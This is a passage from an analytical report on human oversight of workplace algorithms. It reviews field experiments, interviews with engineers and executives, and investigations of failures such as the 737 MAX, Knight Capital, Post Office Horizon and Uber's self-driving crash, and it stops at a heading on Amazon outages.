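Employees might disregard an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with whether they understand it. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, developed an algorithm for a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Each week the algorithm chose which drinks to stock in each machine and updated its estimates from the sales. In simulations, it increased revenue.

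In the field experiment, the algorithm's advice didn't help because workers mostly ignored it, even though they had financial incentives to raise sales, according to a research summary from the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023). An earlier summary, HKUST (2022), reports that the best performers were the most likely to ignore the advice, and that workers' main reason for not following it was the extra work. A clearer explanation of the algorithm would not have reduced that work.

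Kawaguchi also asked workers to predict how well new drinks would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting estimates. This made workers, especially high performers, slightly more willing to follow the algorithm. Like the peer involvement at Tapestry, this result suggests that people accept advice more readily if they or their colleagues contributed to it. But workers could have followed the advice more often just because it now resembled what they would have done anyway. Even workers who adopted the algorithm tended to avoid using it on the busiest machines.

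Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca put more weight on trust. They studied how closely managers at the fashion retailer Zara followed a system that recommends clearance discounts, and they describe users' lack of trust in such tools as a major obstacle that leads people to stick with what they did before. Low reliance could therefore come from distrust at one company and a heavy workload at another, and a count of overrides wouldn't show which.

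A company can also use overrides to improve the algorithm. At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, packers received instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing.

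The study distinguishes two ways in which packers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer uses information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution, for instance by seeing that a soft toy will squash. In a complexity deviation, she is unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because the items fit the box only in one awkward arrangement. Calling both "overrides" hides the fact that a complexity deviation, unlike an information deviation, may not be a correction but only a sign that the instructions were too fiddly.

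Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

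The algorithm had begun to give instructions that the packers were more likely to follow; the packers themselves had not become more obedient. Adapting the algorithm in this way is a much better response to frequent overrides than ordering people to comply. It works well for boxes because workers pack so many of them and a bad choice usually wastes only seconds or some cardboard. When more is at stake, a company would have to find out which overrides were corrections before adapting the algorithm to them, because the algorithm could otherwise learn to anticipate its overseers' bad habits.

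### The price of a rule people can follow

The Tapestry study compared models that performed about equally well, but a company may find that its best opaque model is more profitable than any rule simple enough to explain. Companies usually argue about this difference without a figure for it. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimated it for one marketing campaign, though the estimate concerns explanations to customers and involves no employee overrides.

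Zhang required the whole targeting rule to fit into a short sentence, such as one that sends the offer to every Chicago customer who has bought nothing for 30 days. The sentence is the rule itself, so it is an interpretable model rather than a post-hoc explanation. An algorithm searches combinations of conditions for the most profitable rule.

The data came from a retailer's December 2003 experiment on 176,961 households, in which randomly selected households were sent a $10 discount offer. Because the selection was random, researchers can estimate what any targeting rule would have earned without running a new campaign. The best one-sentence rule had three conditions, all based on a customer's spending in earlier holiday and spring seasons. It would have earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the best black box, but 38 cents more per customer than sending the offer to everyone.

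The simple rule captured about three-fifths of the black box's gain over a blanket mailing (38 of 61 cents). Whether that makes the rule worth using depends on what the company wants from it. Sales staff could tell a customer exactly why she didn't receive an offer, and a manager could spot an unsuitable condition before the campaign started. Zhang's calculation doesn't include the value of catching such a mistake.

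Zhang also shows that finding the best one-sentence rule directly from the data is more profitable than building a black box first and then approximating it with such a rule. A company that knows it will need a comprehensible rule should therefore look for one from the start.

The 7.5% loss from using an interpretable rule comes from one promotion more than two decades ago, so it is not a general figure. The rule also had to be short, a limit few factories would need, since a maintenance engineer can use a rule with ten conditions if she has time to read it. With different data, the black box's advantage could be much larger, or there might be none, as seems to have been roughly the case with Tapestry's two models.

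### Results that profit doesn't capture

These experiments measured sales, profit or time, which suits decisions about handbags and cardboard boxes. Applying their conclusions directly to a system that can injure people would be a mistake. Suppose a chemical company earns an extra 1 million euros a year by blocking its operators' overrides, but this raises the annual chance of an accident costing 500 million euros from 0.1% to 0.5%. The expected cost of the extra risk is 2 million euros a year, so the policy loses money on average. But a two-week experiment would almost certainly show a profit, since the chance of an accident in that time is about 1 in 5,000. Even over 20 years, there is a 90% chance that no accident would happen.

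Profit figures also understate the value of cautious oversight. When an operator shuts down a plant because a reading looks odd, that week's accounts include the lost production but not the cost of any explosion she prevented. An experiment like Zalando's would therefore tend to classify her shutdowns as bad overrides. Similarly, if a packer chooses a larger box because forcing items into a small one hurts her wrists, measuring packing time would capture the delay but not the injury she avoided.

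Fairness can also reduce profit. Zalando's managers gave every country the same discount, which Huelden and colleagues treat as a weakness because it ignores differences in demand. But a customer who discovers that the same coat is cheaper across the border may find the difference unfair. The researchers accepted a similar limit in their own tests. They randomised products rather than customers, partly because most online retailers consider it unethical to charge different people different prices for the same thing. They did not base that decision on profit, and a profit-maximising algorithm would have had no reason to make it.

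Zhang gives an example in which profit and the law conflict. A company with 10 million customers would lose an expected 2.3 million dollars a month by switching to the comprehensible rule. If the penalty for not explaining its decisions were 20 million dollars and regulators enforced it 10% of the time, the expected penalty would be 2 million, and the company might decide to break the law. Zhang concludes that regulators may need higher penalties or stricter enforcement. The example also gives a company's directors a reason to decide which legal and ethical limits apply before running an experiment to find which policy earns the most.

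## Interviews and workplace studies of trust and oversight jobs

Field experiments can show that employees lost money by overriding an algorithm, but to find out why, researchers interview employees or watch them at work. Vending-machine workers in Tokyo, for example, ignored their algorithm mainly because following it meant extra work. Interviews and workplace studies can also include people whom experiments tend to miss, such as the managers who decide how much checking a system needs. But most of these studies are small, and they are a poor guide to how common a problem is.

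### What engineers at a chip maker want to know

Infineon Technologies makes computer chips, which involves coating wafers with very thin films. Measuring a film's thickness takes time and money, so virtual metrology replaces some of these measurements with a model that predicts the thickness from the machine's sensor readings. For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) asked four Infineon engineers, in interviews of about 15 minutes each, what they would need before they trusted such a system.

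Two of the four were process engineers, who keep the machines running reliably from day to day. The other two were development engineers, who work out new "recipes", the settings for making a product. Their questions about the AI differed, and Mević and Krivić compared them with what current explanation methods provide.

| Role | What the engineer wants to know | What current methods provide | What might help |
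|---|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | What went wrong, and where should I look? | Feature scores, which don't locate a fault in the machine | Explanations that trace a fault to a step in the process |
| Process engineer | Is the system working properly right now? | Nothing, because explanation methods don't monitor the system | Automatic checks and alerts |
| Process engineer | Does it know about maintenance, or a new recipe or product? | Models that ignore such changes | Explanations that take these events into account |
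| Development engineer | How does it reason, and can I trust it in unusual cases? | Little insight into a black box's logic | Documentation of the algorithm |
| Development engineer | How confident is it, and did it have enough data? | Usually no measure of uncertainty | Confidence scores and warnings about thin data |
| Development engineer | What happens if I change this setting? | Feature scores, which don't answer "what if" questions | Counterfactual explanations |

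None of the engineers asked for feature scores, although SHAP is well established in virtual metrology. Such scores would do little to answer the last question in the table, because models with identical scores can respond differently to the same change.

Several of the other questions have little to do with explaining a prediction. A process engineer who asks whether the model accounts for yesterday's maintenance may just need someone to connect the maintenance log to the model. No display can settle who is responsible for the system's mistakes, and both groups wanted management to decide this before anyone uses the system.

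The features people ask for may not help them. The development engineers wanted confidence scores, but such scores made no significant difference to the students in Pharmer's navigation experiment. The engineers know far more about their process than those students knew about ships, so the scores might be more useful to them. Infineon would have to test this, ideally on incorrect predictions.

Mević and Krivić conclude that explainability is a condition for trust and adoption, but the interviews only partly support this. The engineers called current AI systems black boxes and wanted to know how they work. But when describing how they would come to trust one, they mostly talked about its record. One would run the AI alongside the existing procedure and compare the results. Others mentioned lower scrap rates or several years of correct predictions. This is close to London's argument for judging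 a system by evidence of its performance.

The engineers were also describing a system they barely used in their daily work. Only one reported using AI at all, for occasional coding and research. The interviewer asked them, "Would you like to know how AI systems make decisions?", and few people would say no to that question. Mević is affiliated with Infineon, and the engineers could amend their transcripts before approving them, so anyone with a low opinion of the company's AI projects had some reason to soften their criticism.

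With two people in each role, a difference between roles could easily be a difference between individuals. Even unanimous agreement among four engineers is weak evidence of what their colleagues think. Mević and Krivić chose the four to vary in role and seniority, and describe the findings as exploratory. Even four engineers chosen at random could all agree when only about half of their colleagues share the view.

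### Managers who oversee pricing and lending systems

For *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Salgado-Criado interviewed ten executives in Spain between March and May 2023, for about an hour each. They worked for airlines, hotels, banks and retailers, and included three directors of data science, three operations managers and a human resources manager. Salgado-Criado also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist for comparison. Only the bankers said they were responsible for applications that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

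The executives did not agree on what oversight means. Some meant making decisions with the AI's help, while others meant watching its results or dealing with exceptions. Salgado-Criado proposes a strict definition, under which an overseer stands outside the whole process and can change or withdraw whatever controls it. On this view, the inspector who approves each circuit board is part of the control process, and her production manager is the overseer. Gaube and colleagues would count both as overseers, in different layers. The strict definition would not justify taking away the inspector's stop button, but it is useful because it makes clear that someone also has to check her, since she may be tired or under pressure.

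Much of these managers' work involved changing what an algorithm aimed for rather than catching its mistakes. At a retail chain, an algorithm set prices that maximised margins, but store managers sometimes needed to clear excess stock, so the data science director's team changed the model. A hotel company's algorithm chose photographs for travel websites and kept picking pictures of girls in swimming pools. The pictures brought in bookings but didn't suit the brand, so the marketing manager had the algorithm adjusted.

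Opacity is a bigger obstacle to oversight when the output looks normal than when its errors are visible. The marketing manager could see what was wrong with the photographs without knowing how the algorithm had chosen them. But when a bank's software classified a customer's sarcastic message, "You must be proud of what you just did", as joyful, a manager looking at a chart of customer sentiment would have had no sign of the error.

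The executives often said that more complex models work better but are harder to explain, which may lead people to rely on them too much. Part of their worry about opacity was that staff would trust the system too much, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. Some would give up explanations in low-risk applications if the results were clearly better.

In every application the executives described, the company had given the oversight role to a person mainly so that someone would be accountable. Wanting someone to be accountable is different from believing that a person will catch errors, and it could produce the moral crumple zones that Elish warns about. The executives noted that results are hard to attribute. If bookings fall, the cause might be the algorithm's price, the analyst who approved it or a change in the market.

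### Views from different levels of a factory

Executives may see a system differently from the people who work beside it. Moencks, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Augmented Workforce*, asked people at three levels of industry about assistance systems, which range from augmented-reality glasses to exoskeletons. The paper reports 27 interviews, but its list contains 24 interviews and three training courses that the researchers observed. Nine of the interviewees were managers or industry experts, six worked in industrial training and nine were apprentices. The courses covered metalwork, lean production and project management and lasted 32 hours in total.

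People expected assistance systems to be useful for thinking tasks, such as working out the cause of a problem. Many operators rejected devices attached to their bodies. Managers thought few factories would ever run without people, and that workers would need more assistance as products became more complex. The apprentices leaned towards a future in which robots do most of the production and people handle maintenance and problem-solving. Some apprentices saw new technology as support, while others saw it as a step towards replacing workers like them.

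An apprentice who expects a system to take her job has a reason to resist it that no explanation of its outputs will remove. This complicates the claim that opacity erodes trust, because if a survey asked only whether she trusts the system, her answer would not show whether she objected to its opacity or its purpose. The study is limited as evidence about oversight because it covered assistance systems in general, many of which involve no AI, and because apprentices have not yet spent years supervising a machine.

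Researchers and practitioners may mean different things by trust and control. In *Cyber-physical systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Clemmensen, Moghaddam and Norbjerg reviewed research on systems that combine software, machines and people, then compared its conclusions with the views of industry experts. They found some agreement but also fundamental differences, and concluded that the research needs further development before those experts can use it effectively. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, the review covered 60 papers and the differences concerned trust, oversight and control. The Infineon interviews suggest one possible difference. Researchers often treat trust as an attitude that a better display can adjust, whereas the process engineers talked about scheduled validation runs and safety limits.

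Managers can also influence trust without changing the system. The review *Trust in AI* (2024) describes research in which support from top managers increased employees' trust in AI, while age, gender, education and position had no significant effect. At Tapestry, respected colleagues seem to have had a similar influence. But those colleagues had tested the model on real decisions, whereas a director who backs an AI project may never have examined its outputs. If her support raises trust in a bad system as much as in a good one, it makes it harder for employees to rely on AI appropriately.

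### What people say and what they do

Interviews and surveys record what people say about their trust, which may be a poor guide to their behaviour. An employer surveying those of Jones's students who received no feedback would have concluded that they could tell a bad chatbot from a good one, but the students followed both about equally.

Larger samples don't solve this problem. The OECD's survey can estimate how many managers think people can't follow a tool's logic, but not what those managers do about it. An engineer who wrote "I always check the readings" on a questionnaire might check them only when she isn't busy.

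Observation shows behaviour more directly than interviews do, but it takes much longer. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years studying how four groups at an investment bank used analytical software. People sometimes "black boxed" their tools, trusting them without understanding how they worked, so the opacity came partly from the users. The groups validated their financial analyses in two distinct ways. Since they all worked for the same bank, this suggests that whether anyone questions a tool may depend on how a team works as well as on the tool.

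In an invented example of how the division of work could matter, a junior analyst at a bank enters figures into a valuation program, and her manager uses the result to advise a client. The analyst assumes that the manager would notice an implausible valuation, and the manager assumes that the analyst understands the program. Both are diligent, but neither examines the program's assumptions. The bank could fix this by making one of them responsible for testing how the valuation changes when an assumption changes.

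Researchers need a company's permission to watch its staff. Companies that are proud of their oversight are probably more likely to agree than companies that have just had an accident, so published studies may give too favourable a picture. Staff may also check more carefully while a researcher is watching, although this is harder to keep up during a two-year study than during an afternoon visit.

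### Who may stop the system

Researchers have paid less attention to the design of oversight jobs than to how workers feel about AI. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and the workplace. Of these, 87 addressed workers' psychological and social conditions, 14 had direct evidence on who has the authority to make decisions, and 4 dealt with how companies divide tasks between people and AI. The working paper calls decision authority the main constraint on making workplaces more human-centred. That may be true, but the shortage of studies on decision authority is not evidence for it.

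Espinal Maya illustrates the argument with two manufacturers that buy the same AI. One sends the AI's recommendations to supervisors, who pass on instructions. The other lets operators see the reasons for a recommendation and override it, and has higher productivity and lower staff turnover. Espinal Maya claims this reflects a pattern in recent research. But the cited studies measured how much AI helped customer-support agents, consultants and writers, so they are weak evidence about whether a machine operator should be able to stop a system.

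Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An operator whose contract allows her to stop the line has formal authority. If the plant manager questions her for an hour after every stop, she has little real authority and will probably wait until she is certain, by which time the line may have produced another hundred faulty boards.

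Salgado-Criado lists several ways to respond to a problem with an AI system, including isolating a single case, overriding a decision, steering the system into a safe state and shutting it down. A factory could match these responses to the people who are likely to notice a problem first. The inspector might set aside a whole batch without asking for approval, the shift leader might switch the line to manual inspection, and the production manager might withdraw the network. The Infineon engineers wanted clear responsibility before deployment, which supports writing such rules down in advance. None of the interview studies tested whether dividing authority this way leads to earlier or better interventions.

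### How many cases one person can review

Suppose a company asks one person to review 500 AI decisions in a seven-hour shift. The reviewer would have about 50 seconds for each decision, which is ten times as long as the Siemens workers spent on a circuit board but not long enough to read a loan application.

The 50-second figure also leaves out pauses. If breaks, messages and handing over to the next shift take an hour, she has 43 seconds per case. If 5% of the cases are doubtful and need five minutes each, those 25 cases take just over two hours, which leaves about 30 seconds for each of the others. If she becomes more careful and treats 10% as doubtful, the rest get 15 seconds each. Under a fixed quota, the more doubtful cases she examines properly, the less time she has for the rest. The company would need about one and a half people to give 5% of cases five minutes each and the others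 the original 50 seconds.

Even this calculation assumes she is equally fast and alert all day. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* criticises production schedules for making the same assumption, and cites a simulation in which ignoring fatigue after periods of heavy work reduced a workshop's efficiency. A review by Lantu and Lestari (2026) notes that there is no manufacturing-specific framework for mental workload. A company therefore has to find a safe caseload for itself. It could plant errors and measure what share of them reviewers catch at different speeds and times of day.

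Sometimes a system makes more decisions than any realistic number of people could review. The hotel companies in Salgado-Criado's study set a price every day for each room type, rate and future date in each hotel. A chain with 40 hotels, five room types, four rates and a year of dates would set 292,000 prices a day. Reviewing each one for 50 seconds would take nearly 580 people. Overseers of such systems look only at cases that the software flags as exceptional.

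Flagging gives reviewers more time for each case, but it helps only if the flags pick out enough of the errors. In another invented example, 10 of the 500 decisions are wrong. A reviewer who spends 50 seconds on each of the 500 and catches 40% of the errors finds four. If she instead spends about four minutes on each of 100 cases, she might catch 90% of the errors in them. She would then find about two errors if the 100 cases were chosen at random, and about six if the flags picked out seven of the ten errors. The flags have to pick out at least five for her to find more errors than she would by checking every case briefly.

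This is a hard test for an AI that decides which of its own outputs to flag, because it may be confident about its worst mistakes. The bank's software could have had high confidence when it classified the sarcastic customer as happy. Someone who doesn't know that the software was confident should check a small random sample of unflagged cases to see how often this happens.

The managers in Salgado-Criado's study tended to examine many individual cases at first, then move to summary figures once a system seemed reliable. They recognised that they might then rely on it too much. Checking fewer cases is a sensible use of time, but it can also make managers complacent. A company could set a minimum number of individual checks that applies however well the system performs, though nobody in these studies had tested such a rule.

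### Where doubtful cases go

A reviewer who can't decide within the 50 seconds she has for a case needs someone to send it to. Sending it to a second reviewer who sees the same score on the same screen doubles the cost and may add nothing, so the second reviewer needs different information, more time or more authority.

Banks often get different information by asking the applicant. According to Salgado-Criado, companies commonly respond to an unexplained result by requesting more documents instead of announcing a decision. The documents can help by giving the overseer other evidence about the case. But the customer has to do the work, and she may not know that a model's result raised doubts about her or what would resolve them. If the bank asks only to avoid giving a reason, it hides the problem and delays the loan.

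Information from inside the company can be just as useful. A manager at a fashion retailer pointed out that a horrible dress may not sell even at the right price. Shop staff may notice the problem within a day, while the person overseeing the pricing model sees only weak sales and may cut the price again. Salgado-Criado's interviewees considered it crucial that overseers can talk easily to the departments that have this kind of information.

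In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose showing factory inspectors some of this information on screen. When the AI is unsure about a product, the inspector would see similar past cases, labelled by both the AI and human inspectors. A timeline would show when inspectors had corrected the AI, which could reveal, for instance, that corrections cluster after each change of material. The proposal draws on a research review and two years of workshops and interviews with companies in the car, aerospace and coatings industries. The paper doesn't state how many people took part, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the design improves inspection.

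Whoever receives the doubtful cases also has to report back. An inspector who sends 25 boards a day to a quality engineer and never learns which were faulty can't improve, and she may start guessing to save time. Feedback made Jones's students less reliant on a bad adviser, which is some reason to expect it would help the inspector too.

### Keeping manual skill

Like Bainbridge, Oppermann and colleagues worry that automation will erode people's expertise. They set out ten principles for preserving inspectors' expertise, including clearly defined roles, training adapted to each person's level and records of past problems that people can use without the AI. They also recommend capturing tacit knowledge, which experienced workers use but find hard to put into words. Written records would help a new inspector learn what a rare defect looks like, but they can't replace the experience of finding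 one.

Salgado-Criado describes two ways of keeping people in practice. Overseers and the staff who make decisions with the AI can swap roles to learn each other's jobs. Companies can also train people with simulations built from logs of past events, as the nuclear industry does with its operators. These simulations also prepare people for stress. One retail analyst called the discount season fun but very stressful. The laboratory experiments support practice with failures more directly than these interviews do, but they lasted hours rather than years.

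One Infineon engineer suggested running an AI alongside the old procedure. While both were running, the engineers would keep their skills, because they would still measure films and could see where the predictions were wrong. But the savings come when the measurements stop, and then the engineers lose practice and the company loses the results it needs to check the model. The company could instead keep measuring a random share of the wafers indefinitely. Similarly, a reviewer of 500 cases could judge 25 of them without seeing the AI's output. At 50 seconds each, these would take about 21 minutes of her shift, and she would have had to review them anyway.

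Companies may have an economic reason to leave some decisions to employees even when an AI would make them more accurately. In Espinal Maya's theoretical model, a firm gives a decision to either an AI or an employee. An employee who knows that the AI will decide has less incentive to develop her own judgment, so the firm may prefer to protect that judgment by leaving the decision to her. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the firm expects to need her judgment later, which is hard to estimate before the AI has failed.

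### Workers' part in choosing and testing a system

Workers often know things that a system's developers don't. The Infineon engineers said every machine behaves differently and it is hard to monitor everything that affects the process. If they helped choose the test cases, they could include a machine just after maintenance or the first batch of a new product, where a model trained on normal operation is most likely to fail.

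*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a survey of published academic research, finds that workers almost never take part in the adaptive processes that affect their tasks and workloads. The survey found no validated system that measures workers' fatigue, adjusts the schedule to it and takes their feedback into account, though companies may have such systems without having described them. It also warns that monitoring workers' bodies without being open about the purpose can make them fear for their privacy and their jobs.

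In interviews by Moencks and colleagues, 12% of the coded material from managers and industry experts was about how to introduce new systems, a theme that included taking part in their development. None of the material from apprentices was about this. The apprentices may still have been interested in taking part, but the researchers asked each group different questions and concentrated on acceptance with the apprentices. That choice treats apprentices mainly as people who will accept or reject a finished system.

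Salgado-Criado recommends involving analysts and line managers in maintaining an AI system, including the design of its screens, alerts and procedures. Such involvement may have made people at Tapestry and the vending-machine company more willing to accept advice. But it could also weaken oversight, because an inspector who helped design a network may find it harder to believe that it is wrong. A factory could test this by training two groups of inspectors, involving only one in choosing and testing the network, and comparing how many of the network's errors each group catches.

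## Investigations of failures in companies and industrial systems

Researchers who study people at work are rarely present when a system fails badly. Investigators arrive afterwards, but many can compel companies to provide logs, emails and testimony, so they can often reconstruct what an overseer saw and did. Every failure raises the same questions about what the overseer could see, how much time and authority she had, what she believed about the system, and what changed afterwards.

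Boeing's 737 MAX, the trading firm Knight Capital and the British Post Office's Horizon system are among the best-documented cases, but all three involved conventional software. Programmers wrote its rules, and an engineer with access to the code could have read them. These cases show what happens when software is opaque to its users and managers, but they provide little evidence about the opacity of learned models. The cases of a self-driving test car and a series of outages at Amazon are more relevant to that opacity.

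### Pilots who did not know about a control function

The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it to make the new model handle like older 737s. MCAS relied on just one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A similar sequence killed 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

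The Lion Air pilots could feel the nose dropping, but they also had a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Their manuals did not describe MCAS. In their final 2019 report, Indonesia's accident investigators listed this omission among nine contributing factors, along with MCAS's reliance on one sensor and a replacement sensor that a workshop had miscalibrated.

The pilots had the authority to stop MCAS, using two cockpit switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator.

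Boeing could have reduced this opacity with a page in the manual, since its engineers knew exactly what MCAS did. But knowing about MCAS did not save the second aircraft. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued instructions after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew used the switches. The aircraft was then flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, better epistemic access did not make up for a lack of causal power.

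Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months. Before the FAA let it fly again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, activate only once per event, and never push the nose down harder than a pilot could pull it up. The FAA also required simulator training. Most of these changes limit what the software can do, so they protect passengers even if a pilot misunderstands it.

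Investigators agree that MCAS acted on false readings in both crashes, but disagree about other causes. Ethiopia's final report attributed the sensor fault to an electrical problem, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. The NTSB also objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

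### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital's staff had plenty of information on 1 August 2012, but little of it reached the right people in a usable form. The main source for this account is an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Knight technician failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent the company's share orders to the market. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not test Power Peg again.

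When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept buying and selling for each order without keeping track of what it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, all mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The warning may have been less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight, depending partly on how many similar messages staff received on ordinary mornings, which the SEC does not report.

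Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms and did not display the account's limit, so anyone watching had to know it already. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped orders after the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If these had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about one second, too quickly for a person watching a screen to enforce the limit. On the same assumption, a person who disconnected the system after ten minutes would have prevented more than three-quarters of the positions.

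Nobody disconnected the faulty system in time, partly because Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should do so. The staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading, but they could not see what was causing the errors. In one attempt they removed the new code, probably because it was the latest change, from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and caused more errors.

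Knight's managers also trusted their controls too much. The compliance department had checked a list of existing controls and concluded that they met the SEC's rules, without considering what would happen if the order system went wrong. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send bad orders.

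Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, responded to incidents and linked its financial limits to automatic blocks on orders. The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the whole episode. This conclusion about what might have happened is plausible, but less certain than the findings about which server held which code.

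### Branch accounts that nobody could check

The damage at Knight was visible within minutes, but managers at the Post Office treated the damage there as evidence against the people who reported it. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster liable, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting.

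When Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed a shortfall, a subpostmaster could count her cash but could not inspect the software or the records held by Fujitsu. She could call a helpline, though many callers later testified that staff told them nobody else had the problem. Unlike a pilot in an emergency, she had years to investigate, but she had no authority to correct the figure. In 2019 the High Court in London found that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely.

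The public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 of them were convicted. Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew of bugs in the system and that Post Office officials "should have known" it was faulty. City AM's opening sentence goes further, stating that managers at both companies knew of the flaws, which is a different fault from failing to find out and calls for a different remedy.

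What senior managers believed is still partly disputed. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, told the inquiry she had been "too trusting", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. Williams has already concluded that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Horizon case therefore does not fit neatly with the claim that opacity erodes trust, because many users came to distrust the system while the organisation with the power to correct it kept insisting that it was sound.

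A good overall record could have supported that insistence. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software wrongly shows a shortfall in one result in 1,000. It would be right 99.9% of the time but still create 120 false shortfalls a year. Each subpostmaster sees only her own branch's results, so only someone comparing branches can spot the pattern. Gaube and colleagues assign this job to systemic oversight, and here it belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

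Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A defendant who cannot see inside the system will struggle to find that evidence. The government asked for views on this presumption in January 2025.

Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024, and victims had received more than £1 billion in compensation by June 2025. Williams recommended that claimants receive what a civil court would award them, and the UK government published its *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) that October. These measures compensate for the harm, but they do not show whether future accounting systems will be easier to challenge.

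The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report covers the human impact and compensation, and leaves most questions of responsibility to five later volumes. Williams, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, insists on publishing the later volumes together because the events in volumes 2 to 5 are "inextricably linked". Before publishing, the inquiry must give everyone it criticises a chance to respond. Police are also investigating. *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, by Computer Weekly, reports that officers had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution. They aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could be delayed by up to five years without nearly twice as many investigators.

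### The driver of a self-driving test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles per hour, using software that relied partly on machine learning to identify what its sensors detected. A human overseer sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 final report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

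The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

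The overseer could have steered or braked at any time. She could not tell that the software kept changing its classification of the object ahead, but she didn't need to, because she could have watched the road. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and too few measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and managers rarely checked the footage from the camera that recorded the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Some readers interpret her case as an example of Elish's moral crumple zone, although she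 had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island.

Uber restored the second crew member, monitored drivers in real time and removed the one-second delay. It also kept on the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which it had previously switched off during automated driving.

The crash is the clearest example of automation bias among these cases, but it doesn't show how much the opacity of a learned model contributed. The one-second wait and the loss of the movement record were design decisions that engineers could have read and changed. The crash was also a road accident, and an official report of similar depth on a learned model in a factory is hard to find.

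### Amazon's disputed outages

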